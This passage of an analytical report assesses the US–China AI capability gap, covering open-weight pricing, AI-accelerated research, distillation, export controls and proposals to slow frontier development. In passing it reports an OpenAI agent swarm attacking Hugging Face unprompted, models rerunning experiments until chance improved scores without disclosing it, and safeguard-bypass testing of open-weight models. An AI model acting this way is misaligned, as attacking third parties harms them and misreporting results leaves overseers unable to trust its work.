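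Much of that money never reaches the developer, because anyone can run an open-weight model and sell access to it. Z.ai put GLM-5.3 Flash on OpenRouter on 26 August at half price and published the weights. A day later 12 other companies were offering the model, and by 15 September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai. Total use of the model grew by 17% over those 20 days, but Z.ai's share fell from 88% to 22%, so its sales volume dropped by about 70%. Other companies were selling DeepSeek's V4 Pro at up to 87% below the official price, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli yapay zekâlar kullanımda zirvedeler ama gelir üretmekte zorlanıyorlar* (2026).

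Moonshot is trying to recover some of this income. Its licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to the model and have more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement. Moonshot has reportedly asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their K3 revenue. A court might not enforce the licence, because it is legally unsettled whether a model's weights can be copyrighted.

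### Does a short lead earn enough?

One view is that cheap models will destroy the return on frontier spending. If a Chinese lab can offer nearly the same quality within months, American labs will have to cut prices before recovering their costs. Chatham House made a version of this argument in *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025), and it became more popular after Kimi K3. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) warned that America's best models could become expensive niche products. PixelMind AI reports that Ali Ghodsi, head of the data company Databricks, has described customers doing most of their work with a cheap open model and turning to OpenAI or Anthropic only when it fails.

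The opposing view is that the profit is in the niche. Evli divides the market into a crowded cheap layer, where competition removes the profit, and a premium layer for the hardest work, which OpenAI and Anthropic dominate. As cheap models improve, they take over easier tasks, but better frontier models keep making new tasks possible. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which produces better AI.

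The figures for 2026 support the second view, at least for Anthropic. Chinese models' share of OpenRouter rose from about 20% in June 2025 to 48% a year later. Yet Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times what it had been a year earlier, which suggests that Chinese models were not taking its customers. Even among Chinese models, quality commands a premium. Kimi K3, then the best of them, cost 17 times as much per token as V4 Pro.

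That premium can move quickly. OpenAI's share of business spending on OpenRouter, measured against Anthropic's, rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% after GPT-6 came out, then fell to the mid-30s, according to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), which describes a Wall Street Journal chart. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that customers stay even after a benchmark lead fades, because they have built the model into their software and compliance procedures. That may be true of large companies with direct contracts, but on OpenRouter, where switching is easy, many customers left within weeks.

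So the nearest threat to an American lab's income in 2026 was another American lab. A six-month lead over China is worth a lot to the leading company and much less to the one behind it, although both have to pay for frontier research. The loop also hasn't yet had to support the spending both companies have promised for the rest of the decade.

### If the money runs short

American labs need new capital mainly to keep growing. If investors stopped providing it, the chips already in data centres would keep working, and the price of renting them would probably fall as cloud companies looked for customers. But OpenAI would struggle to meet its commitments, and Oracle and Nvidia, which rely on it as a major customer, would lose sales. By our formula, the US would lose 2.9 months of its lead if the shortage of capital eventually halved its advantage in computing power.

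Chinese labs need much smaller sums. Moonshot's latest round raised $3.5 billion at a $35 billion valuation, according to Cunningham. That would pay for the computing of about 14 programmes like Kimi K3's, at $245 million each, leaving aside staff and the cost of serving users. DeepSeek took money from outside institutions for the first time in July. After pausing its next round, it was seeking $7.4 billion at a $74 billion valuation by late August, according to Nolan (2026) in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*.

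These valuations are very high relative to the labs' revenue. Rhodium calculated that investors were valuing DeepSeek at 163 times its annualised revenue and Moonshot at 50 times, compared with 34 for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. Rhodium put DeepSeek's revenue at $500 million, but Epoch AI's figure of $1 billion would reduce the multiple to about 80. Logan Wright of Rhodium expects Chinese labs to depend heavily on a favourable stock market, which he considers a risky bet in China.

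The Chinese government would soften some of the effects of a capital shortage. State-linked sources provided over 60% of the capital invested in Chinese AI chips and servers, but Wright doubts that the government will finance frontier labs directly, according to TVN24's *Chińskiej AI przybywa klientów ale to Amerykanie pokazują jak tą technologię komercjalizować* (2026). DeepSeek may be an exception because it is now partly state-owned, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can pay for models out of their other businesses, so a shortage would hurt Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax most.

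Restrictions on buying chips also limit those three labs more than a lack of money does. Moonshot could raise another $3.5 billion and still not be allowed to buy Nvidia's current chips.

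## Whether the gap will widen or close

The gap in months changes only when one side improves faster than the other. If the leader gains L points a year on some scale and the follower gains F, the backward-looking gap grows each month by:

1 − (F ÷ L) months

A follower that improves at three quarters of the leader's speed therefore falls another three months behind every year. From our estimate of six months in December 2026, the gap would develop like this:

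| Follower's speed ÷ leader's | Gap in December 2027 | Gap in December 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 months | 18 months |
| 75% | 9 months | 12 months |
| 90% | 7 months | 8 months |
| 100% | 6 months | 6 months |
| 110% | 5 months | 4 months |
| 125% | 3 months | None |

To forecast the gap, we have to identify what could speed up or slow down either side, roughly estimate each effect, and decide in advance what evidence would show that we were wrong.

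The table assumes constant speeds. If the leader has only just sped up, the gap doesn't change at first. Suppose two countries are six months apart and improving equally fast, and then the leader doubles its speed. For the next six months the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached before the change, so the gap stays at six months. After a year the gap is nine months, and after two years it is 15 months.

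### AI that speeds up AI research

AI that helps develop better AI could widen the gap more than anything else, because the lab with the best internal model and the most compute to run it should gain the most. METR spent 11 weeks working with Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true multiple could easily be 1.3 or 3, according to extracts quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

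The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of ECI, on which its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range: 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

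Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to grade. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them 12 times as productive, but METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae.

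The speed-up is hard to see in public models. As thezvi concedes, their scores could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with progress otherwise at the old rate. The speed-up is clear only when METR includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Chinese labs can't use those models or train on their outputs. Anthropic is also keeping the methods secret. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions partly as a way to avoid giving other developers a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

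Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The lab tracks its progress with an index of 92 tests, which has risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). That is 30% faster, but the difference isn't statistically significant. AI writes over 75% of DeepMind's production code, but people still have to work on about 88% of the changes. Google attributes Argon's above-trend score to more compute and investment.

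A 30% increase is also the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to. But a large stock of chips doesn't produce a speed-up by itself, since DeepMind probably had more computing power than Anthropic at the end of 2025.

AI is much less impressive when it does research alone. In a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new post-training method. The target was the improvement human researchers had achieved in a recent paper, which neither model had seen. Sol reached 35% of that improvement on a generous reading, but its method slowed training, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for this. Fable 5's method didn't help at all. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and neither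 properly disclosed this. Newer models that already knew about the paper still fell short of its result.

That test covers only one discovery, but *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. According to the paper, agents now make progress on research tasks whose results are easy to verify, but such tasks are narrow. Both results are consistent with METR's finding that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people.

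If American labs doubled their speed and Chinese labs didn't, the gap would eventually grow by six months a year. But Chinese labs use AI in their research too. scaling01 found that Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing GPU kernels, the low-level programs that determine how quickly chips run an experiment. If Chinese labs got every speed-up six months after American labs did, the gap would stay at six months, although the difference in capability would keep growing.

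If American labs had sped up 1.9-fold in October 2025 and Chinese labs hadn't sped up at all, the gap would now be around ten months. We estimate that it is seven to nine months when unreleased models are included. Chinese labs have therefore probably sped up as well, though the figures are too rough to be sure.

### Losing chips and training data

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. One person told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had already delayed the release. The new limits on renting chips abroad could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to around mid-2027.

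A longer release cycle widens the average gap. A model that is five months behind on its release day will be 11 months behind six months later if nothing has replaced it, so the average over a six-month cycle is eight months. If Moonshot's cycle stretches to 12 months, as it fears, the average rises to 11 months, with a peak of 17 just before the next release. The delay would therefore add three months to Moonshot's average gap. It should add less to China's overall gap, because other labs release models in between, unless the late models are also weaker than they would have been.

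To limit the damage, Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, The Business Times reports. The newspaper also reports that Moonshot has begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models now that Anthropic's and OpenAI's are harder to exploit.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap to widen in the near term, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He expects the loss of training data to hurt first, because it affects the post-training of smaller updates, while the loss of chips will hurt the big pre-training runs behind new flagships.

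The Institute for Progress estimates that America's 16-fold advantage in training compute would give it a 13-month lead without distillation, and that distillation cuts this to about 6.5 months (Heffernan 2026, *United States vs China*). Our formula gives 11.5 months for the same advantage, so the 13-month figure is reasonable. The 6.5-month reduction may not be due to distillation alone, since Chinese labs can also skip the leader's failed experiments, which could account for some of it. We can therefore treat 6.5 months as the most that perfect defences against distillation would add to the lead.

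Tom's Hardware's projection of a gap of up to nine months is therefore plausible. The gap would grow from six months to nine by December 2027 if Chinese labs improved at three quarters of the American speed. But the projection has no date, so nothing can prove it wrong.

### What could narrow it

According to Interconnects, quick releases are probably the main reason Chinese labs stay close to the frontier. Quick releases can reduce the public gap by at most the time American labs hold back their finished models, and our six-month estimate already includes that reduction. They could become more important if AI systems need user data to improve themselves, because a lab that releases sooner would collect that data sooner.

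Published methods narrow the gap only until American labs adopt them.

Chinese chips will help Chinese labs close the gap, but slowly. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, when Huawei plans its first AI chip with stacked layers of processing circuits. Nvidia should have stacked chips two years earlier. Heffernan reports in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that Chinese memory output is growing faster, and that the manufacturer CXMT has begun making a more advanced type of high-bandwidth memory on a small scale.

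A power shortage could also slow the US down. Heffernan cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centres will be short of about 49 gigawatts by 2028. At Colossus 2's efficiency, that much power would run 58 million H100-equivalents, almost three times the world's total at the end of 2025. A shortage would affect the gap mainly by holding back American growth. Heffernan goes further, concluding that energy will decide the contest and that China has plenty, but extra electricity won't help Chinese labs until they have more chips. By Heffernan's own estimate, the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use no more than a tenth of China's data-centre capacity.

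A voluntary delay, such as Anthropic putting off its next pre-training run by six weeks or more, can't set a lab back by much more than the length of the delay.

| Driver | Direction | Rough size | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted research | Widens | 0–6 months a year | Chinese scores rise as fast as American ones, including unreleased models |
| Fewer rented chips | Widens | Up to 3 months, once | Kimi K4 arrives in early 2027, no further behind than K3 was |
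| Less distillation | Widens | 0–6.5 months, once | Chinese labs lose the data but not their position |
| Faster Chinese releases | Narrows the public gap | 1–3 months, already counted | American labs release sooner and the gap stays the same |
| Chinese chips and memory | Narrows | Little before 2029 | A leading model trained only on Chinese chips appears by 2027 |
| US power or money runs short | Narrows | 2.9 months per halving of the compute advantage | American computing power keeps growing as planned |
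| Voluntary US delays | Narrows | About the length of the delay | Delayed labs catch up with their old schedule |

The sizes are our rough estimates, and they overlap too much to be added together. For instance, a lab with fewer chips also has less compute for AI research assistants.

### Two strategies that look more alike

"American scale against Chinese efficiency" is a much less accurate summary now than it was in early 2025. DeepSeek-V3 had 671 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, possibly because it is bigger. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, has said that Opus and GPT models are similar in size to a Cursor model with 1.5 trillion parameters. scaling01 believes he was referring to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4.

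Chinese labs are also raising billions of dollars, and Chinese capital spending is growing about as fast as American. Heffernan puts 2026 spending at $764 billion for five American companies, up roughly 76%, and $102 billion for four Chinese ones, up over 80%. If both kept growing at those rates for another year, the ratio of American to Chinese spending would only fall from 7.5 to 7.3.

American labs care more about efficiency than they used to. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Google spent months falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic despite its enormous computing power, and now advertises Gemini's low cost more than its capability, according to Khaleej Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026).

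The chip shortage will hurt Chinese labs more as they move closer to the American approach, so convergence won't necessarily bring the two sides level. Chinese labs have adopted bigger models without getting the chips that make them easy to train. Mythos Preview is rumoured to have 10 trillion parameters, and scaling01 reports that SpaceX, OpenAI and Meta are working on models of that size. If Moonshot scaled K3 up to 10 trillion, with the same share of active parameters and our guess of 35 trillion training tokens, pre-training would take about six months on the 20,000 chips it reportedly leases. K3 would have needed 51 days on the same chips.

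### Trend lines that disagree

scaling01 extended the trends for both countries on two indexes in the summer of 2026 and got opposite results. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027, and Moonshot passes Anthropic as early as February. On ECI, Chinese models never catch up.

Part of the reason is that the indexes measure different things. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Chinese labs are particularly good at those. ECI covers a broader range of tasks.

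Whether the gap is widening or closing depends as much on which labs are compared as on which index is used. On ECI, Anthropic was gaining 18.1 points a year excluding Mythos Preview, Z.ai 16.2, OpenAI 14.3 and Moonshot 13.8. At those rates, the gap between Moonshot and Anthropic grows by nearly three months a year, while the gap between Z.ai and OpenAI shrinks by a month and a half.

The forecast that China would overtake the US can no longer be checked exactly. In late October Artificial Analysis changed its method, and Chinese open models lost tens of per cent of their scores overnight, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*. A trend line drawn on the old version can't be continued on the new one. But Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, so Moonshot is very unlikely to be ahead by February.

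The ECI forecast is more useful because it comes with dates. Leading Chinese models should reach Mythos Preview's level around 7 March 2027, with a 90% range from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027. The public can't use Mythos Preview, so Claude Fable 5, which scored only a point lower, is easier to compare with. Naming a model is also better than naming a score, because scores change when Epoch AI updates the scale. Fable 5's score went from 160 in July to 162.5 in August.

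Since Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the date on which a Chinese model first matches it will give us the public gap directly:

| First Chinese model to match Fable 5 | Public gap at that point |
|---|---|
| Late December 2026 | 6.5 months |
| Early March 2027 | 9 months |
| Mid-June 2027 | 12 months |

The middle row is the best forecast for early 2027. It implies that the gap will widen by about three months even if Chinese labs stay on their earlier trend, because the frontier jumped so far in the spring of 2026.

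### How earlier forecasts turned out

In February 2025 DeepSeek-R1 trailed the best American model by five points in Arena's ratings, Heffernan notes. If the trend had continued, the gap would have closed within the year, but in March 2026 it was 39 points. No Chinese model released in 2025 passed OpenAI's o3 on ECI. Stanford's AI Index nevertheless said in April 2026 that the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. A few weeks later CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's newest model was eight months behind.

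Predictions of Chinese parity tend to follow big Chinese releases such as R1 and Kimi K3, when the gap is smallest and the Chinese trend looks steepest. Timing can just as easily make forecasts too pessimistic about Chinese labs. The gloomy forecasts of November 2026 came soon after several strong American releases, while the next Chinese flagships were still unfinished.

Some leaders of Chinese labs were more cautious than Stanford. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen team, put the chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years below 20%, according to Chip.pl's *Szanse Chin na wyprzedzenie USA w wyścigu o AI są małe* (2026). Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, thought the gap might even be growing, because American labs keep many of their best models private. METR's findings support that. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, was more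 hopeful, citing how quickly China had scaled up electric cars. Lin's and Yao's forecasts run to 2029 at the earliest, so it is too early to judge them.

Forecasts of how much AI speeds up research have so far been too low. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. Anthropic's published estimates rose from at least 1.5 times to 1.7 times in the weeks before METR put the speed-up at 1.9 times.

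### Three scenarios for December 2028

The odds here are our judgement, since no formula can combine drivers this uncertain.

The most likely outcome, at about even odds, is a public gap of four to ten months. In this case, American labs keep accelerating, but Chinese labs get much of the same benefit a little later, and Huawei's chips replace enough of the lost foreign capacity to keep the Chinese labs going. A Chinese model should then match Fable 5 by about March 2027, and GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 should both be out by the summer. VOA reports that Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge calls 2027 "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

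The gap has perhaps a one-in-three chance of exceeding ten months. That would require Chinese labs to average less than 83% of the American speed for two years, which could easily happen if AI took over most of the research at American labs. Lab employees interviewed for a report by Gladstone AI in October expected AI to begin improving itself without people within three to 12 months, while OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028. FutureSearch gives Google DeepMind a roughly 30% chance of reporting by the end of 2027 that it has crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research. An earlier sign of a widening gap would be a refusal to license overseas data centres that serve Chinese labs, which have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. If no Chinese model has matched Fable 5 by mid-June, a gap of more than ten months becomes the most likely outcome.

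That leaves about one chance in six of a gap below four months. For that to happen, Chinese labs would have to improve at least 8% faster than American ones for two years. They probably couldn't do that with their own chips alone, so the American labs would also have to slow down, through a lack of money or electricity or a long pause. The first signs would be cuts to the hyperscalers' spending plans for 2027, or delays of several months at more than one lab.

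The public gap could also close because American labs stop releasing their best models. Public scores would then level off while the labs' internal scores kept rising, and only an outside evaluator with access like METR's could tell the difference.

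## What a lead of a few months is used for

If American labs are six months ahead, they could in principle slow down by six months without falling behind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made roughly this argument in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants AI companies to improve their models more slowly because AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to.

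Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But in a passage Qian quotes, he says any slowdown is "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", chiefly China's. If American labs slowed down by more than that lead, Chinese labs would overtake them.

### How much slowing a lead allows

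We can turn this into a simple calculation:

time until the lead is gone = lead ÷ (1 − American speed ÷ Chinese speed)

In this section, "lead" means the forward-looking gap, which includes unreleased models. Nobody has measured that gap for December 2026, so we use our estimate of the backward-looking gap between labs, which is seven to nine months.

| American speed ÷ Chinese speed | Time until the lead is gone |
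|---|---|
| 0% (a complete stop) | 7–9 months |
| 50% | 14–18 months |
| 75% | 28–36 months |

If American labs would otherwise have matched the Chinese labs' speed, the total delay is seven to nine months in every row. That is less than the year or two Amodei would like, so he also wants to lengthen the lead and eventually coordinate with China.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the calculation's assumption that Chinese labs would keep progressing at the same speed. It compares them to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream and, like the Institute for Progress, estimates that without a leader to follow they would be about twice as far behind. If American labs held each finished model back for another six months, Chinese labs would have to wait another six months to learn from it, so the true gap might not shrink. ChinaTalk thinks limits on American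 labs' computing power would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it.

This is a good reason to expect Chinese labs to slow down as they catch up. But the effect depends on how much they still learn from American models. If the new defences against distillation work, Chinese labs are already doing without much of that help and would lose less from an American slowdown.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the US has room to slow down because its main advantage is in computing power. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which lets it do research about 1.9 times as fast. The American lab could therefore match the Chinese lab's speed with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety or for serving customers.

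Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies kept theirs separate. A single Chinese project could have matched OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, but only by taking over more than 60% of the AI chips that Chinese companies could use.

### The six-week delay

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed speed limits for AI development and said Anthropic had already put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. He called the delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

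The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay matters much less than that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though this is probably a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so much of the time isn't lost.

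Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland gives estimates for both:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
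| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, but they show why subtracting the length of a pause directly from the lead is a mistake, because the effect on the lead depends on which work stops.

The delay could even protect the lead. If the theft of Anthropic's weights would wipe out a six-month lead, a six-week delay would have to reduce the chance of theft by about 23 percentage points to be worthwhile. A delay of two and a half days would have to reduce it by only 1.4 points.

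Some critics doubt that the delay is a sacrifice. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knows the original schedule, and that its October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic could check the dates, but nobody has published such a check. The longer restriction on Claude Mythos is easier to verify. Amodei wrote in October that holding it back from February to June probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

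Others object to Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei is calling for a slower race while running the company that is winning it. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes the plan as a cartel of the biggest American companies, in which Anthropic accepts a restriction and then asks governments to impose it on competitors. Anthropic would benefit from rules that slowed its rivals more than itself, which is a reason to let someone else set the rules. But this doesn't affect the estimate of how far American labs can slow down.

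Lifland instead complains that Amodei's plan relies too little on China. The AI Futures Project believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead. It wants American labs to pause AI research as soon as possible and the US to seek an international deal. If China refused, the labs would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

President Trump rejected a slowdown altogether, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*.

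### Would any lead feel big enough?

Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the US needed to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian concludes that they want the lead to be as large as possible. If so, no measurement of the gap will settle whether the US can slow down, because people can always find another Chinese advantage to worry about.

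Three of the advantages they cite are talent, electricity and data. Qian thinks all three are poor evidence that China is about to catch up:

- **Talent:** Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much as American ones, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic.
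- **Electricity:** China generates about twice as much as the US, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and electricity can't replace missing chips.
- **Data:** Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web, so labs in both countries pre-train on much the same material. The specialised data for post-training matters more now, and China's industry for producing it is young.

The talent figures are weak evidence, because they cover only people who had already moved to the US. They don't measure how many good researchers China trains and keeps, and DeepSeek's success suggests that the number is large. Qian's other point about electricity, that Americans have more per person, isn't very relevant, since a data centre needs spare power in one place. But the main argument is right. We calculated earlier that even free electricity would offset only a modest difference in the cost of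 equipment.

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire takes nearly the opposite view of the same three inputs, saying that China equals or surpasses the US in data, talent, electricity and algorithms, and that chips are the only American advantage. Both still conclude that chips are what hold China back.

History supports Qian's claim about psychology. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, some experts thought the US was at least three years ahead (Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*). American labs didn't use that lead to slow down. Amodei says slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers couldn't have learned much about safety from models that weak. By the time the extra months would have been useful, the lead had shrunk to less than a year.

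Roger Dearnaley, in a comment on StanislavKrym's post, suggests that Anthropic recently felt able to delay partly because Chinese labs had begun to fall behind. This is only a guess about the company's reasons, but if he is right, a larger lead does make some people more willing to slow down, which counts against Qian.

A government could avoid Qian's problem by setting a minimum lead in advance. For example, it might allow a slowdown until Chinese labs were within three months of US labs. The minimum would have to leave room for error, since our estimate of the public gap could be off by two months in either direction.

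### Do export controls lengthen the lead?

Amodei wants to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and improve protection against theft and distillation (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). His case depends on timing. In January 2026 he wrote that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that those years would probably include the "critical period" for building very powerful AI (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He now supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills on chip exports (thezvi, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

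We can use our formula for lead time, with the same growth rates as before, to estimate what controls are worth. We start from China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents:

| Change | Chinese compute | Effect on the American lead |
|---|---|---|
| China receives 3 million H200s | +107% | 3 months shorter |
| China receives the 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong | +21% | 0.8 months shorter |
| China loses all rented foreign capacity | −30% | 1.5 months longer |
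| China loses rented and smuggled chips | −46% | 2.6 months longer |

The first row is a scenario McGuire analysed when the US government decided to allow H200 sales in December 2025. The 30% comes from an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, and the 46% from the Institute for Progress figures we used earlier.

These estimates are probably too low for the labs that rely most on foreign chips. They also assume that Chinese computing power keeps tripling after the initial change. If controls slowed its growth as well, the lead would keep getting longer.

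McGuire's forecasts have held up well on Huawei and less well on China's response. McGuire calculated that Huawei would produce at most 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and Epoch AI's later estimate was just under 4%. McGuire called China's refusal to import some American chips "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", but when Washington approved the much better H200, the Chinese government still restricted imports. McGuire also cited a Goldman Sachs projection that Chinese cloud companies' capital spending would stay largely flat, but Chinese spending grew by about 80% in 2026.

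Restricted chips also reach China despite export controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says SemiAnalysis has data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up there. At Colossus 2's efficiency, that would be almost 1.8 million H100-equivalents, though older chips would provide fewer. Either way, the total is well above Epoch AI's middle estimate of 660,000 smuggled by the end of 2025.

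Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the best-known opponent of strict controls. He says Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls and that its Chinese competitors have since become "giants" (ChinaTechNews, *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). In remarks prepared for Congress on 1 December, he argued that restrictions give Huawei a protected home market from which it can expand abroad, as it did in 5G mobile networks (IBTimes UK, *We Cannot Make the Same Mistake*). George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group also expects a complete ban to leave more of the market to Huawei (IBTimes Australia, *Jensen Huang's Nvidia Exit Could Hand China's AI Chip Market to Huawei*).

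Huang is right that the controls have pushed China towards its own chips. But easing them in 2026 did not win the market back, because the Chinese government preferred to keep supporting domestic suppliers. Huawei's output also remains far below Nvidia's, even with a protected market. The controls therefore help the US now, at the risk of a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s. That is a good trade if Amodei is right that the next few years are critical, but Huang's argument becomes much stronger if powerful AI takes 15 years to arrive.

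When we compared the two countries' methods, we found less evidence for the related claim that the shortage gave China an advantage in efficient models.

Export controls cost American companies money, but Nvidia can bear the loss for now. China provided 20–25% of its revenue before the controls, according to McGuire. In the quarter ending in October 2026, licensed chip sales to China brought in $2.4 billion, about 2% of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue. Nvidia didn't lose the whole difference, because it was struggling to meet demand elsewhere and could use the same production capacity for other customers. If American demand for chips fell, losing China would hurt Nvidia much more.

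### What Chinese officials and labs want

The Chinese government's 2017 AI plan aims to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses more on putting AI to use, with a target of over 70% take-up of AI agents and devices by 2027. Chinese diplomats are also promoting their own approach to AI governance at the United Nations. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes this as a challenge to American influence. Xi Jinping has called for "openness" in AI development.

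The Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That reaction is understandable, since Amodei's plan would combine cooperation with China and restrictions on its chips.

Chinese labs talk more about chips than about beating the US. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company was aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can, and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. After the new rental rule in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said, "It sets everyone back in China." Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term data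 centre target, The Straits Times reports.

Qian warns against treating Chinese policy documents as evidence of what China can already do. They are better evidence of priorities, and their emphasis on everyday use of AI suggests that a small lead at the frontier may matter less to the Chinese government than to the US government.

### How long before anyone can download it

American labs can block dangerous requests, monitor users and ban accounts, but not when a model is running on someone else's computer. Since the best Chinese models are usually open-weight, the American lead is also the time between a capability appearing behind American safeguards and anyone being able to download it.

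Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only four months behind in cyber skills, and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop working attacks on software. They also blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the safeguards of the American models it was compared with. The model appeared harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese open-weight models. But CAISI tested only attempts to get round the safeguards with clever prompts, and anyone running an open-weight model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards in other ways.

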